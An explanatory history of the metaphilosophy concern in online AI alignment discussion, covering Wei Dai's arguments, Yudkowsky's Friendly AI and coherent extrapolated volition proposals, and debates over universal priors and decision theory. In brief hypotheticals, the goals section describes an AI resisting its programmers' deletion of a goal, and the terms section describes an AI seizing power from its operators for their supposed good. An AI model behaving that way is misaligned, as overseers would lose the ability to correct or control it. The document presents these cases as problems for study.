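# Origins of the metaphilosophy concern in online AI alignment discussion

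## What metaphilosophy is and why AI safety writers took an interest in it

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it succeed. It is a small academic specialty, but since about 2010 a few writers on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from very capable AI systems, have treated it as a practical problem. They expect such systems to act on answers to philosophical questions, or to help people act on them. They think nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to build it into a machine, or to check whether a machine is doing it properly. The main proponent of this view is Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography. Several prominent alignment researchers have replied that the problem is real but can wait.

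Philosophy is hard to define. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions for which they have no other established method. By that standard, how to weigh one person's freedom against another's happiness is a philosophical question, but what temperature a liquid boils at is not. The definition also explains why fields keep separating from philosophy. Physics was once "natural philosophy" and became a separate field when its practitioners had methods of their own.

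Academic metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, what its point is and how one should do it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy*. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai added a question that academics had seldom needed to ask: "how should we program an AI to do it?" A philosopher can be good at philosophy without being able to explain how, but someone who wants to write that ability into a program needs the explanation. Machine learning has since weakened this point, because models now learn many skills from examples that no programmer could spell out, though someone still has to judge whether a model has learned the right skill.

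### Why progress in philosophy is hard to recognise

Suppose a student claims that there is no largest prime number and offers a proof. A classmate who doubts it can check each line, and must either find a faulty step or accept the claim. If the student claims instead that a pill lowers blood pressure, a large enough trial will show whether it does.

Now suppose the claim is that lobsters are conscious, meaning that a lobster feels something when a cook drops it into boiling water. Biologists can record its nerve activity and film its movements, but two people can agree about every recording and still disagree about whether it feels anything. One argues that its nervous system is too simple, the other argues that simple systems can feel, and each has a reply to the other's latest argument.

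Dai draws the same contrast in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. A proof settles a debate in mathematics, perhaps after a couple more rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but in philosophy there may be no number of rounds that is always enough. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may go back and rewrite its own output. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually stops rewriting and leaves a correct answer. It may well do so, but someone watching it can never tell whether its current answer is final.

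Philosophy's record fits this picture fairly well. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers compared the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed for mathematics in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Mathematicians had clearly solved around ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more, but philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's. Chalmers also used a 2009 survey that asked philosophers at 99 leading departments thirty questions. A little under half of them replied. Only one view, that the external world is real and we can know about it, got more than 80 percent support. On 23 of the questions, the most popular answer got less than 60 percent.

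Areas of philosophy that succeed become separate sciences, and one could object that this is the only reason philosophy looks stuck. Chalmers responds that this explains the lack of agreement among philosophers but does not refute it. He also thinks philosophy makes some progress, since philosophers have become good at ruling things out and agree, for instance, that knowledge is more than justified true belief. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that philosophers make progress but have not come to agree on which answers to the large questions represent it.

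Some people think this matters less than it seems to. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but points out that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as when a reader sees that a great philosopher's work is very good without being able to write it. That seems right about recognising skill, but it is less clear that people can recognise true answers in the same way. The blogger allows that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

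Dai and others want to understand *philosophical competence*, which is the ability of a human or machine to make progress on philosophical questions and to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

### An example: the emulated person

Most unanswered philosophical questions have been safe to leave unanswered, because little that was irreversible depended on the answers. Advanced AI could change that. The standard example is a machine, not yet built, that scans a person's brain in complete detail and runs a working model of it on a computer. The model, called an emulation or upload, has the person's memories, tells the same jokes and says it feels fine. If the scan destroys the brain, should anyone accept the procedure?

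That depends partly on whether the emulation is conscious. Some philosophers hold that a mind is a pattern of processing, so anything that runs the pattern has the mind. Others hold that consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, and that a simulated brain doesn't feel anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Asking the emulation doesn't help, because a faithful copy of someone who says "I am conscious" will say it too, whether or not it is true.

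It also depends on whether the emulation, if it is conscious, is the same person. A computer could run two copies at once. According to an argument on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, if both copies were literally the original person, they would also be the same person as each other, yet one can die while the other carries on. The blog compares this to the roughly one in 200 early embryos that split into identical twins, neither of which is the embryo they came from. A common reply, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that people should care about whether their memories and character continue, rather than about strict identity.

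Philosophers are divided here too. The 2009 survey included a question about a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a replica elsewhere. According to Chalmers, 36 percent said that the traveller survives and 31 percent that the traveller dies. In 2020, 54 percent of the philosophers who answered a question about uploading itself called it death, and 28 percent called it survival.

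An AI might make the decision or advise the people who do. It could conclude that emulations are conscious and help all of humanity upload. If emulations are not conscious, nobody would be left to notice the mistake, even though the computers' output would still describe billions of contented people. If emulations are conscious but are not the people they came from, everyone who uploaded would have died believing they would live. The AI could instead conclude that emulations feel nothing, run billions of them as unpaid workers, and delete them at the end of each day. If emulations do have feelings, the AI would have caused suffering and killing on an enormous scale, which its records would show only as computing jobs.

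None of these errors corrects itself. A civilisation with a false theory of consciousness could prosper by every measure it keeps, with no failure like a collapsed bridge to reveal the mistake. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai claims more generally that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause "astronomical" waste, meaning the loss of most of the good that the future could have held. Refusing all uploads until the question of consciousness is settled would also do harm if people who could have survived die of old age in the meantime.

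Besides the question of uploading, Dai asks whether moral concern should extend to insects and to some computer programs. An AI that manages farms or creates other AIs would have to answer these questions in practice.

### Terms

*Friendly AI* was the usual term in the 2000s for a very powerful AI designed to bring about a good future. Its designers need either an account of what a good future is or a way for the AI to find out. One early proposal for how the AI could find out, coherent extrapolated volition, was that it act on what humanity would want if humanity knew more and thought longer. Both approaches quickly raise philosophical questions. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai concluded that the designers would have to solve either most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or metaphilosophy itself, and that they had only decades to do it.

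*Intent alignment* is the narrower aim of having an AI try to do what its operator wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the standard definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned in this sense if the assistant was trying to get what the person wanted. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the example of a misaligned AI that works to fill the future with paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

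A *corrigible* AI keeps its operators informed and able to correct it, redirect it or shut it down. An AI can share its operators' values without being corrigible. For example, it might temporarily take power away from them so that it can serve their long-term interests faster or more safely.

*Deferral* means leaving philosophical questions for humans to answer, with AI help, after advanced AI exists. Its supporters can consider the questions hard and important, but they have to believe that humans will still be able to answer them and that nothing irreversible will have gone wrong by then.

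In texts from about 2013 to 2017, "AI control" meant roughly what people now call alignment. Christiano used it that way, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and explains in a postscript to *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that he changed terms after some people objected to "the control problem". More recently, "AI control" has come to mean methods for getting safe work out of models that their developers do not trust. The meaning of "alignment" also varies, and some writers use it for the whole task of getting good outcomes from powerful AI.

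### The places and the people

This discussion took place on a mailing list, blogs and forums, and almost none of it in academic journals. It began on SL4, a mailing list of the early 2000s about the more extreme possibilities of future technology, and moved to Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human reasoning that started in 2006. LessWrong grew out of that blog in 2009 and became the main public forum for arguments about AI risk. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for more technical work, opened in 2018, and researchers' posts usually appear on both sites. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good.

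Eliezer Yudkowsky started SL4 and LessWrong, popularised the idea of Friendly AI, and co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide readership. Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote a newsletter that for several years summarised most of the field's output. Dai has pressed the metaphilosophy concern on SL4 and LessWrong for longer than anyone else. In June 2026 the research group Forethought interviewed him for its podcast, and the first question on its list was whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI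 researcher, came closer than most of these writers to Dai's concern, and in 2018 described MIRI's theoretical research as an attempt to formalise metaphilosophical competence.

Dai thinks people need to understand philosophical competence before very powerful AI arrives, because otherwise they or their AIs may make irreversible mistakes. Christiano and Shah think this work can wait if AIs try to help and leave humans able to correct them.

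## 2001–2009: Early plans to let an AI settle questions of value

Yudkowsky (2001) set out the first detailed plan for a Friendly AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length document published by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He thought programmers might be badly wrong about morality, so he tried to design an AI that could correct their mistakes rather than one that relied on them having worked out ethics.

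### Goals as guesses

Suppose an AI has three goals and treats them as correct by definition. Its programmers decide that the third was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue only two of the goals if it lets them, and all three if it stops them. Judged by its current goals, stopping them is better, so it resists.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as guesses. It would use "Friendliness" to name something outside its own mind, and treat its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. Editing that description would not change what is Friendly, just as editing its concept of the sky to say "green" would not change the colour of the sky. The programmers' statements would be evidence about Friendliness, so an AI that wanted to get Friendliness right would have a reason to welcome their corrections.

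Yudkowsky gave a numerical example in which the AI is considering an action, X, and starts out 90 percent sure that X is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 equally likely worlds, and in each one the programmers approve of X, object to it or type nothing.

| What the programmers type | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is not | New probability that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
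| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

When the AI sees what the programmers type, it discards the worlds where they would have typed something else. If they approve of X, 72,100 worlds remain, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them. One sentence of approval or disapproval nearly settles whether X is Friendly. Silence counts slightly in favour of X, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one.

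All of this depends on the AI's belief that the programmers know what is Friendly, a belief it got from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular but did not think the circularity was fatal. It does limit how far the AI can trust the programmers. If the AI read about human nature and concluded that there was a 0.2 percent chance that its programmers were deluded about how reliable they were, nothing they typed could make it more than 99.8 percent sure of anything, because deluded programmers would also say that they were reliable.

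### When the programmers' philosophy is wrong

An honest mistake by the programmers does limited damage, because the AI can use the other things they taught it to find the error. A deliberate lie is worse, because lying programmers would also have tampered with what they taught it about detecting lies. Yudkowsky used the term "philosophical crisis" for the extreme case, in which the AI meets a moral dilemma unlike anything its programmers prepared it for, or finds a human error so basic that it casts doubt on almost everything they taught it. This differs from a malfunction because the AI is right, and a clear-thinking person who checked its reasoning would find nothing wrong.

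To prepare the AI for this, Yudkowsky wanted to teach it where moral beliefs come from. For example, if someone proposed counting the wishes of people whose surnames start with P half as much as everyone else's, most people would refuse and, if pressed, would say that all people are morally equal. That principle comes from a habit of expecting any difference in treatment to be based on a relevant difference between the individuals. An AI that had learned both the principle and the habit could notice when a programmer's conclusion didn't follow from them. If a programmer approved of something because of a sound principle and a false factual belief, the AI would keep the principle, correct the belief and work out the conclusion again. Programmers could also tell the AI that something seemed wrong to them for reasons they couldn't fully state. The AI would then look for the missing reasons rather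 than drop the belief just because their stated argument had failed.

The AI was to treat its own design in the same way. A typist who means to write "friendly" and sees "frqendly" corrects the q, because it got in by accident. The AI would regard a flaw in its own code as a similar accident, which made what its programmers built differ from what they intended. Ideally, the programmers could tell it that the whole approach was a mistake, and it would rewrite itself.

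Yudkowsky also had to explain why the programmers' intentions were a good standard. He thought people instinctively follow a rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. But there were no valid causes before there was life on Earth, so at some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. Yudkowsky offered a tentative way round this, admitted to being "still slightly shaky on this part", and added that the AI could correct the decision if it was wrong. The plan therefore left a foundational question in ethics to the AI, which would check a person's answer using standards it had learned from that same person.

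Yudkowsky described the task as working out "how to build the best possible philosopher". He tentatively concluded that an AI built this way "has all the structure of a human philosopher" and, with enough moral teaching, could handle any philosophical problem that a human could. That may not be enough, since human philosophers rarely agree. The AI was to check each part of its philosophy against the whole, much as people do, but this would not catch an error that ran through all of it.

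In 2002 Yudkowsky explained on SL4, in a message headed *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, that the aim had been a strategy that would always work, "despite anything I could imagine throwing at it". Errors in philosophy are dangerous partly because the person making them can't imagine them. Yudkowsky had some experience of such errors. *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a later recollection, places the thought "I've been a fool" after some writing from 2002, which would mean that *Creating Friendly AI* was written before that realization.

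### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave a more definite account of what the AI should aim at. It starts by distinguishing what people choose from what they want. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky called what a person wants in this deeper sense their *volition*, so Fred's volition is for box B.

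The proposal, CEV for short, was to do this for all of humanity. The AI would model the people alive when it started and predict what they would want if they were different in four ways:

- **They knew more.** Fred would no longer be wrong about the boxes.
- **They thought faster.** This includes thinking longer and more cleverly, so that they would find better ways of getting what they want.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.
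- **They had grown up farther together.** People change by living and arguing with one another, so the AI would not model what each of them would conclude alone in a padded cell.

People's idealised selves would also decide which of their desires should count, and could change the procedure itself. Yudkowsky intended CEV only as a starting point, since humanity might turn out to want a different kind of AI, a constitution or no AI at all. In the 2001 plan, the AI was to study something outside itself. In a 2004 message to SL4, however, Yudkowsky wrote that the collective volition "is not an external thing" that a separate AI tries to satisfy, because the same process would decide what went into the AI's code.

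Where people's idealised wishes differed, Yudkowsky proposed giving strong and settled wishes more weight than weak or self-contradictory ones, so a clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake on that basis, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Where humanity's course depended on decisions people had not yet made, the AI would keep the options open.

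Yudkowsky changed this part two days after writing it. He decided that rules for weighing wishes might suit the world that people eventually chose to live in, but could do harm in the starting procedure. If every change needed a compromise, humanity might never be able to replace a bad set of rules.

There were some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor thinking, which the idealisation would remove. Hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Still, Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. In that case, he thought the AI should fail visibly and shut down, and its programmers should not force an answer from it.

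Humanity might also agree on something terrible. If 80 percent of people remained selfish after idealisation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out with a built-in bill of rights. That would amount to programmers taking over the world, and Yudkowsky expected to get at least three rights wrong in any list of ten. The main protection would be a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve it or stop the project, but could not change the outcome.

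### What the designers would still have to decide

CEV left most moral questions to idealised humanity, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Someone has to decide whose wishes count at the start. Yudkowsky chose the humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees.

Someone also has to choose between one collective answer and a separate answer for each person. Yudkowsky chose the collective answer because a group can later decide to let individuals go their own way, while separate individuals could not change the rules between them. Another reason was that an AI that extrapolated each infant separately might turn it into something very strange, since an infant's mind contains no plan to become an adult human. He accepted that a collective start is wrong if libertarians are right about coercion.

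The designers must also decide what counts as thinking better. One reader suggested that the vision of a few unusually wise people might be a better guide than everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would first need a definition of wisdom, and would have to get it from somebody. Asking "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier" is circular, because the question contains the word it is supposed to define. He proposed starting with improvements that seemed easier to define, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and then asking the improved people what wisdom is. The AI could then make them wiser by that definition and ask again.

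This is where CEV depends most on metaphilosophy. "Knew more" has a clear meaning when the question is which box holds a diamond, but it is much less clear when the question is whether lobsters are conscious, because the AI would need to know the answer before it could give it to anyone. If it doesn't, it has to predict what people would conclude after thinking for longer, which only helps if their way of thinking about such questions leads towards the truth. Yudkowsky noted that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and was content with any that gave people a good world to live in.

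A further problem is that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be a conscious person. To avoid creating and deleting people while working out what humanity wants, the AI would have to identify which models are conscious before it had consulted anyone's idealised views about consciousness. Yudkowsky saw that banning conscious models might distort the AI's predictions on such questions, and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

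Yudkowsky thought that arguing about the AI's goals was "easy, fun, and distracting", and that the hard part was specifying goals in a way that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Members of SL4 who wanted to speculate about what CEV would produce first had to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for 48 hours or $1,000 for a permanent pass, but they could point out problems for free. Putting the technical problem first is reasonable if a technical failure would kill everyone before the philosophy mattered. Yudkowsky later advised against making CEV the goal of the first very powerful AI.

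### What "right" refers to

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed taking the answer that an idealised self would give to a moral question and "call it the right answer". In a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in 2008, he developed this into a theory of what moral words mean, in which "right" refers to a very large computation that human minds carry out imperfectly. Roughly, it is the morality that a person would hold after hearing all the arguments. If that is correct, the designers need a way to point the AI at this computation, which is already in people's heads, rather than a written definition of goodness.

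In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of positions posted without arguments, Yudkowsky insisted that programmers should not give a Friendly AI their personal values. He thought the AI should instead combine the "reflective equilibria" of the whole human species. A person reaches reflective equilibrium by revising their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

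The economist Robin Hanson, who ran the blog with Yudkowsky, objected that a wish for the world to follow a certain procedure is still the programmers' wish, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that dividing a pie into equal shares is different from taking all of it. This answers the charge of selfishness well, but it does less to show that the procedure is neutral, because people can see that slices of pie are equal but have no agreed way to check that an idealisation favours nobody's philosophy.

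A few years later, Dai objected on LessWrong to Yudkowsky's theory of meaning. A typical person's morality might not become coherent when extrapolated. Even after hearing every argument, the person might still have values that conflict or that depend on which argument they heard first. On Yudkowsky's theory, "right" would then refer to nothing. Dai thought the word should still mean something in that case, so the theory must be wrong about its meaning. Dai allowed that better definitions of "extrapolation" and "coherence" might rescue the general approach.

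Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal partly covers this case, since an AI that finds no coherent wishes is supposed to shut down. That would stop the AI from acting on an invented answer. But its builders would still have to decide what to do next, and if "right" refers to nothing, they couldn't use the theory to work out which decision is right.

### How Dai came to the subject

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described coming to metaphilosophy through science rather than ethics. Dai recalled that an interest in science at about ten led to the philosophy of science at about fifteen. By twenty, Dai thought that probability theory, together with a general rule for how likely each hypothesis is before any evidence, seemed to explain why science works.

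Some puzzles remained in anthropic reasoning, which deals with what people can infer from their own existence and their place in the world. For example, what should someone expect to see if a machine is about to copy them, or if they know they will lose their memory? At about 25, Dai asked where probability theory comes from. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had tied it to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and Dai thought an AI might need the correct decision theory. Ten years later Dai asked the same question about decision theory, and the answer seemed to be that it comes from philosophers doing philosophy. Dai wanted to know what they were doing, and whether an AI would need to be able to do it too. Cryptography appears in this account only as "a lengthy side trip".

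Dai gave this account from memory, with rounded ages, and the real path may have been less tidy. In the comments on the post, Dai added another motive, dating from 2012. Metaphilosophy had seemed less likely to do harm than any other AI topic Dai could work on.

Anthropic reasoning and decision theory had both looked like well-defined problems that clever people could solve. Dai and others made some progress on each in turn, but solved neither. That experience also made Dai doubt that the designers of a Friendly AI would solve the rest of philosophy in time.

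## 2010–2013: Wei Dai's case that AI must be able to do philosophy

Dai set out that doubt on LessWrong in 2010, in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. Dai was not optimistic that the builders of a Friendly AI could solve either most of philosophy or metaphilosophy if they had only decades to do it. Metaphilosophy seemed slightly easier, or at least people had put less effort into it. So few had thought about it seriously that some easy discoveries might remain. Dai tried to make a start by asking why humans can do philosophy at all, and whether the truths they find hold for every kind of mind.

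### Why humans can do philosophy

Asking why philosophy works assumes that it does, which many readers doubted. Dai's evidence that it does was the history of probability and decision theory. People once had no concept of probability. They later studied gambles, treated probabilities as degrees of belief, worked out how evidence should change those beliefs, and built a general theory of rational choice. By 2010 Dai and a few others thought they had found mistakes in that theory, which Dai counted as further progress.

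Evolution gives little reason to expect any of this. Natural selection favours abilities that help at the time, and it is hard to see how being good at decision theory would have helped a forager or an early farmer. Dai also thought that a mind could be highly intelligent and still unable to do philosophy. That left three possible explanations:

- Almost every kind of mind can do philosophy, and the exceptions are freaks.
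- Evolution produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else.
- The ability is rare, and humans have it by luck.

Dai could not tell which explanation is right, but the answer matters a lot for AI. If almost every mind can do philosophy, a capable enough AI will probably pick up the ability without anyone planning it. If humans were just lucky, the AI's builders may have to build the ability in deliberately. If the ability was a side effect of something else, whether an AI gains it depends largely on whether the process that produces the AI happens to favour that same thing.

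One commenter mocked the puzzle by rewriting the post about astronomy. In this version, evolution couldn't have known that humans would need to see distant stars, and a webcam can't make them out, yet humans have discovered galaxies. The parody suggests that philosophical ability may be a side effect of other abilities, just as eyes that can spot a predator in the dark can also see stars. Another commenter thought that humans evolved to tell stories and win political arguments, and that minds like that should be able to do philosophy, though not very well. If so, human philosophical ability grew out of a talent for persuasion, even though doing philosophy well requires noticing when an argument is merely persuasive.

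Other readers denied that philosophy had achieved much. They thought Dai's examples looked like mathematics and economics, and Dai had not defined "philosophy." Someone replied that real problems don't arrive as equations, so somebody has to do philosophy before the mathematics can start. A critic answered that success in mathematics had instead inspired people to invent philosophy. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Whatever the work is called, someone has to turn a vague question into a precise one, and an AI that could only solve precise questions would depend on people to do that.

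Another comment raised the possibility that humans have philosophical blind spots they will never notice, because the faculty that would detect the mistakes is the faulty one. A reply argued that humans may well have none, since a single general ability to philosophise, combined with enough intelligence, might overcome them all. Someone else suggested that people use many unrelated rules of thumb, which seldom all fail in the same place. Nobody offered more than a guess about how people decide which rule to trust when the rules disagree.

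### An AI that could not believe the evidence

Dai's example of an intelligent mind that can't do philosophy is an *expected-utility maximiser*, an agent that gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is. The agent judges an action by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. An even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 is worth 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4.

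The agent also needs a *prior*, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in. The agent then revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it learns. Dai gave it a *universal prior*, an idea from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes the method as predicting a sequence from "a mixture of all computable probability distributions". Roughly, every hypothesis is a computer program that could be generating what the agent sees, and shorter programs start out more likely. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. The universal prior thus expresses the preference for simple explanations mathematically, and it covers every pattern that a computer could produce.

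Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and an imaginary device that solves it is called a *halting oracle*. Such devices may not exist, but people can imagine a universe that contains them.

Dai (2005) had told a story about this in a mailing-list message, *is induction unformalizable?*. Aliens arrive on Earth selling what they say are halting oracles, black boxes that answer one question an hour. They give humanity a free sample but forbid anyone to open it. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. People want to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud blocks the sale. It reasons with a universal prior, so it gives halting oracles a probability of exactly zero and concludes that the sample has been right every time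 by chance.

Bayes' rule shows why more testing would not help:

P(oracle, given the answers) = P(the answers, given an oracle) × P(oracle) ÷ P(the answers)

P(oracle) on the right is the prior. If it is zero, the right-hand side is zero, whatever the answers were. If it is very small but not zero, correct answers can still raise the probability that the box is an oracle. Suppose, for simplicity, that the box is either an oracle, which is always right, or a fake that guesses and is right half the time. Each correct answer then doubles the odds in favour of an oracle.

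| Correct answers in a row | If the prior is one in a trillion | If the prior is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000001% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 40 | 52% | 0% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0% |

At one question an hour, someone who began by thinking there was a one-in-a-trillion chance that the oracle was real would be nearly certain of it after about two days. The AI would never come to believe this, because no program can generate a universe with an oracle in it, so the AI's list of hypotheses never included one.

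Dai pointed out that basing the prior on a more powerful computer, one with a halting oracle, leaves the same problem, because the new prior gives zero probability to computers that are more powerful still. Dai had also tried measuring simplicity by the length of a description in set theory, the language in which mathematicians can state most of mathematics. That prior allows for halting oracles but rules out a device that can tell whether any given statement of set theory is true, since such a device has no finite description in set theory. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai made the same argument about priors based on a richer logic.

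Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gave a more general version. For any prior, there is a smallest number to which it gives less than some absurdly tiny probability. That description of the number is short, so a prior that favours things with short descriptions should have given it a much higher probability. Every well-defined prior has a gap like this. Dai did not know whether the right formalism was still to be found, none exists, or the human intuition is at fault.

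### What Yudkowsky and others replied

Several commenters on the 2010 post said that a prior hardly matters because experience soon swamps it. That is true when the prior probability is small, but no amount of experience can raise a probability of zero. Yudkowsky had already given a better reply in the 2009 discussion. He read the universal prior as a list of ways to predict observations, so the agent does not have to believe that the universe is a computer program. A human brain presumably runs on computable physics, so the list also includes the human's way of predicting.

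This limits how badly the agent can do. If the human's method corresponds to a program n bits long, the mixture gives it a weight of about 1/2ⁿ. The agent therefore gives any series of observations at least about 1/2ⁿ of the probability that the human gives it. That gap may be large, but it has a fixed limit, so over a long enough series the agent predicts almost as well as the human on average. By this argument, the AI in the story would learn to expect whatever a sensible human expects from the box. One commenter who had been defending Dai's example thought about this for two days, then withdrew and apologized to everyone.

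Dai had accepted in 2009 that a human couldn't beat the agent at pure prediction, as long as both state their predictions as ordinary numbers, but didn't think this held for decisions. Dai described a betting game based on the "busy beaver" numbers, which are, roughly, the largest numbers that programs of a given size can print before stopping. They grow faster than any sequence a program can compute. The game uses a sequence of 1s broken up by single 0s, with busy beaver numbers setting the lengths of the runs of 1s, so that each run is vastly longer than the last. In every round, betting on 1 pays a fixed 1/2¹⁰⁰, while betting on 0 pays 1 if the next digit is 0 and otherwise nothing.

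A human who recognises the sequence will soon bet on 1 every time, because the runs of 1s are so long that the tiny winnings add up to far more than the occasional prize for a 0. The agent with the universal prior gives some weight to every simple guess about where the next 0 will fall, such as twice as far along as the last one. Whenever it gives such a guess a probability above 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, it bets on 0, and it is almost always wrong. According to Dai, it ends up infinitely far behind the human.

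Commenters objected that the human in this game starts with the advantage of knowing what the sequence is. Dai agreed that explaining how anyone could come to know this is a deep problem. The aliens' box raises a similar difficulty, because an ordinary but enormously powerful computer could pass every test humans can set, and the universal prior gives such a computer a probability above zero. In 2010 Yudkowsky said he found one part of Dai's case potentially convincing, the claim that in a universe with uncomputable physics, someone who reasoned in logic might make better decisions than the agent, though not better predictions.

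Dai's example is therefore weaker than the story about the aliens suggests. The agent would not be helpless when faced with the box, and it might do badly only in universes that don't exist. It is also an idealisation that nobody could build, since the universal prior is uncomputable. But it still can't consider whether its prior is a good one, a question that people did ask and argued about for years. One critic of Dai's post objected that the prior fixes how a Bayesian agent changes its beliefs, so it is unclear what "realising that the prior is wrong" would even mean for such an agent. This objection is close to what Dai was claiming.

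Dai's other example of something the agent would miss was that revising beliefs in the standard way can lead to bad decisions. A puzzle called counterfactual mugging came up in the comments as a case of this. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it will pay someone $10,000, but only if it predicted that they would hand over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Being the sort of person who pays is worth $4,950 on average before the toss (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. An agent that revises its beliefs and then picks the best remaining action will refuse, so the predictor would not have paid it on heads.

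Dai had developed an alternative, updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looked best before the toss. Some commenters on the puzzle thought it was clearly better not to update, one insisted that Bayesian updating is always right, and another thought Dai's theory avoided only a naive kind of updating.

### Whether philosophical truths are objective

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai asked whether the universal prior, if it is wrong, is wrong for everyone or only by human standards. Dai found it intuitively obvious that it is wrong for everyone. On this view, an agent that can't see the mistake is defective, and its failure doesn't make the prior right, just as a theorem is still true when someone can't follow the proof. But Dai wanted to know how anyone could check that intuition.

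Dai thought it was hard to improve on Yudkowsky's account of morality as a computation in human minds, but good decision-making did not seem to depend on the details of being human. This difference is puzzling because ethics and decision-making are both about what one ought to do, and an expected-utility maximiser would ignore arguments about either.

One commenter doubted that there is a contrast, because an agent that loses money by betting according to its universal prior may never have had the goal of making money. Another replied that this defense applies to goals but not to beliefs, since an agent that loses because it expected the wrong digits has made a mistake. A third suggested treating morality and rationality alike, by defining moral agents as those that respond to moral arguments and rational agents as those that respond to arguments about rationality.

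Dai's position was less firm than the post implies. In the comments, Dai leaned towards the view that choosing a prior is more like having values than like discovering the correct decision theory, which would make it much less clear that the universal prior is "wrong". But Dai also sometimes suspected that values have objectively right answers too, and that people are "just too stupid or philosophically incompetent" to have found them.

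This matters a great deal to an AI's designers. If philosophical truths are objective and most minds can find them, two AIs that begin with different assumptions should end up agreeing. But an AI could reason without error and reach conclusions that no human would accept after any amount of thought if the answers depend on how a mind happens to work. Eight years later, a commenter proposed a compromise in which the skill of doing philosophy is nearly universal but the ideas it produces are as specific to humans as human ethics is.

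### Three ways to build the AI

By July 2013 Dai had expanded the choice between philosophy and metaphilosophy into *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*. Dai put "Friendliness" in quotation marks because Dai thought the real aim was "optimality", meaning an AI that loses as little as possible of the good that the future could hold. Such an AI has to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, which is a question for moral philosophy and in turn depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. The AI also needs sound decision theory, epistemology and philosophy of mathematics, or it could go on making bad decisions forever. Together, these fields cover all the major areas of philosophy.

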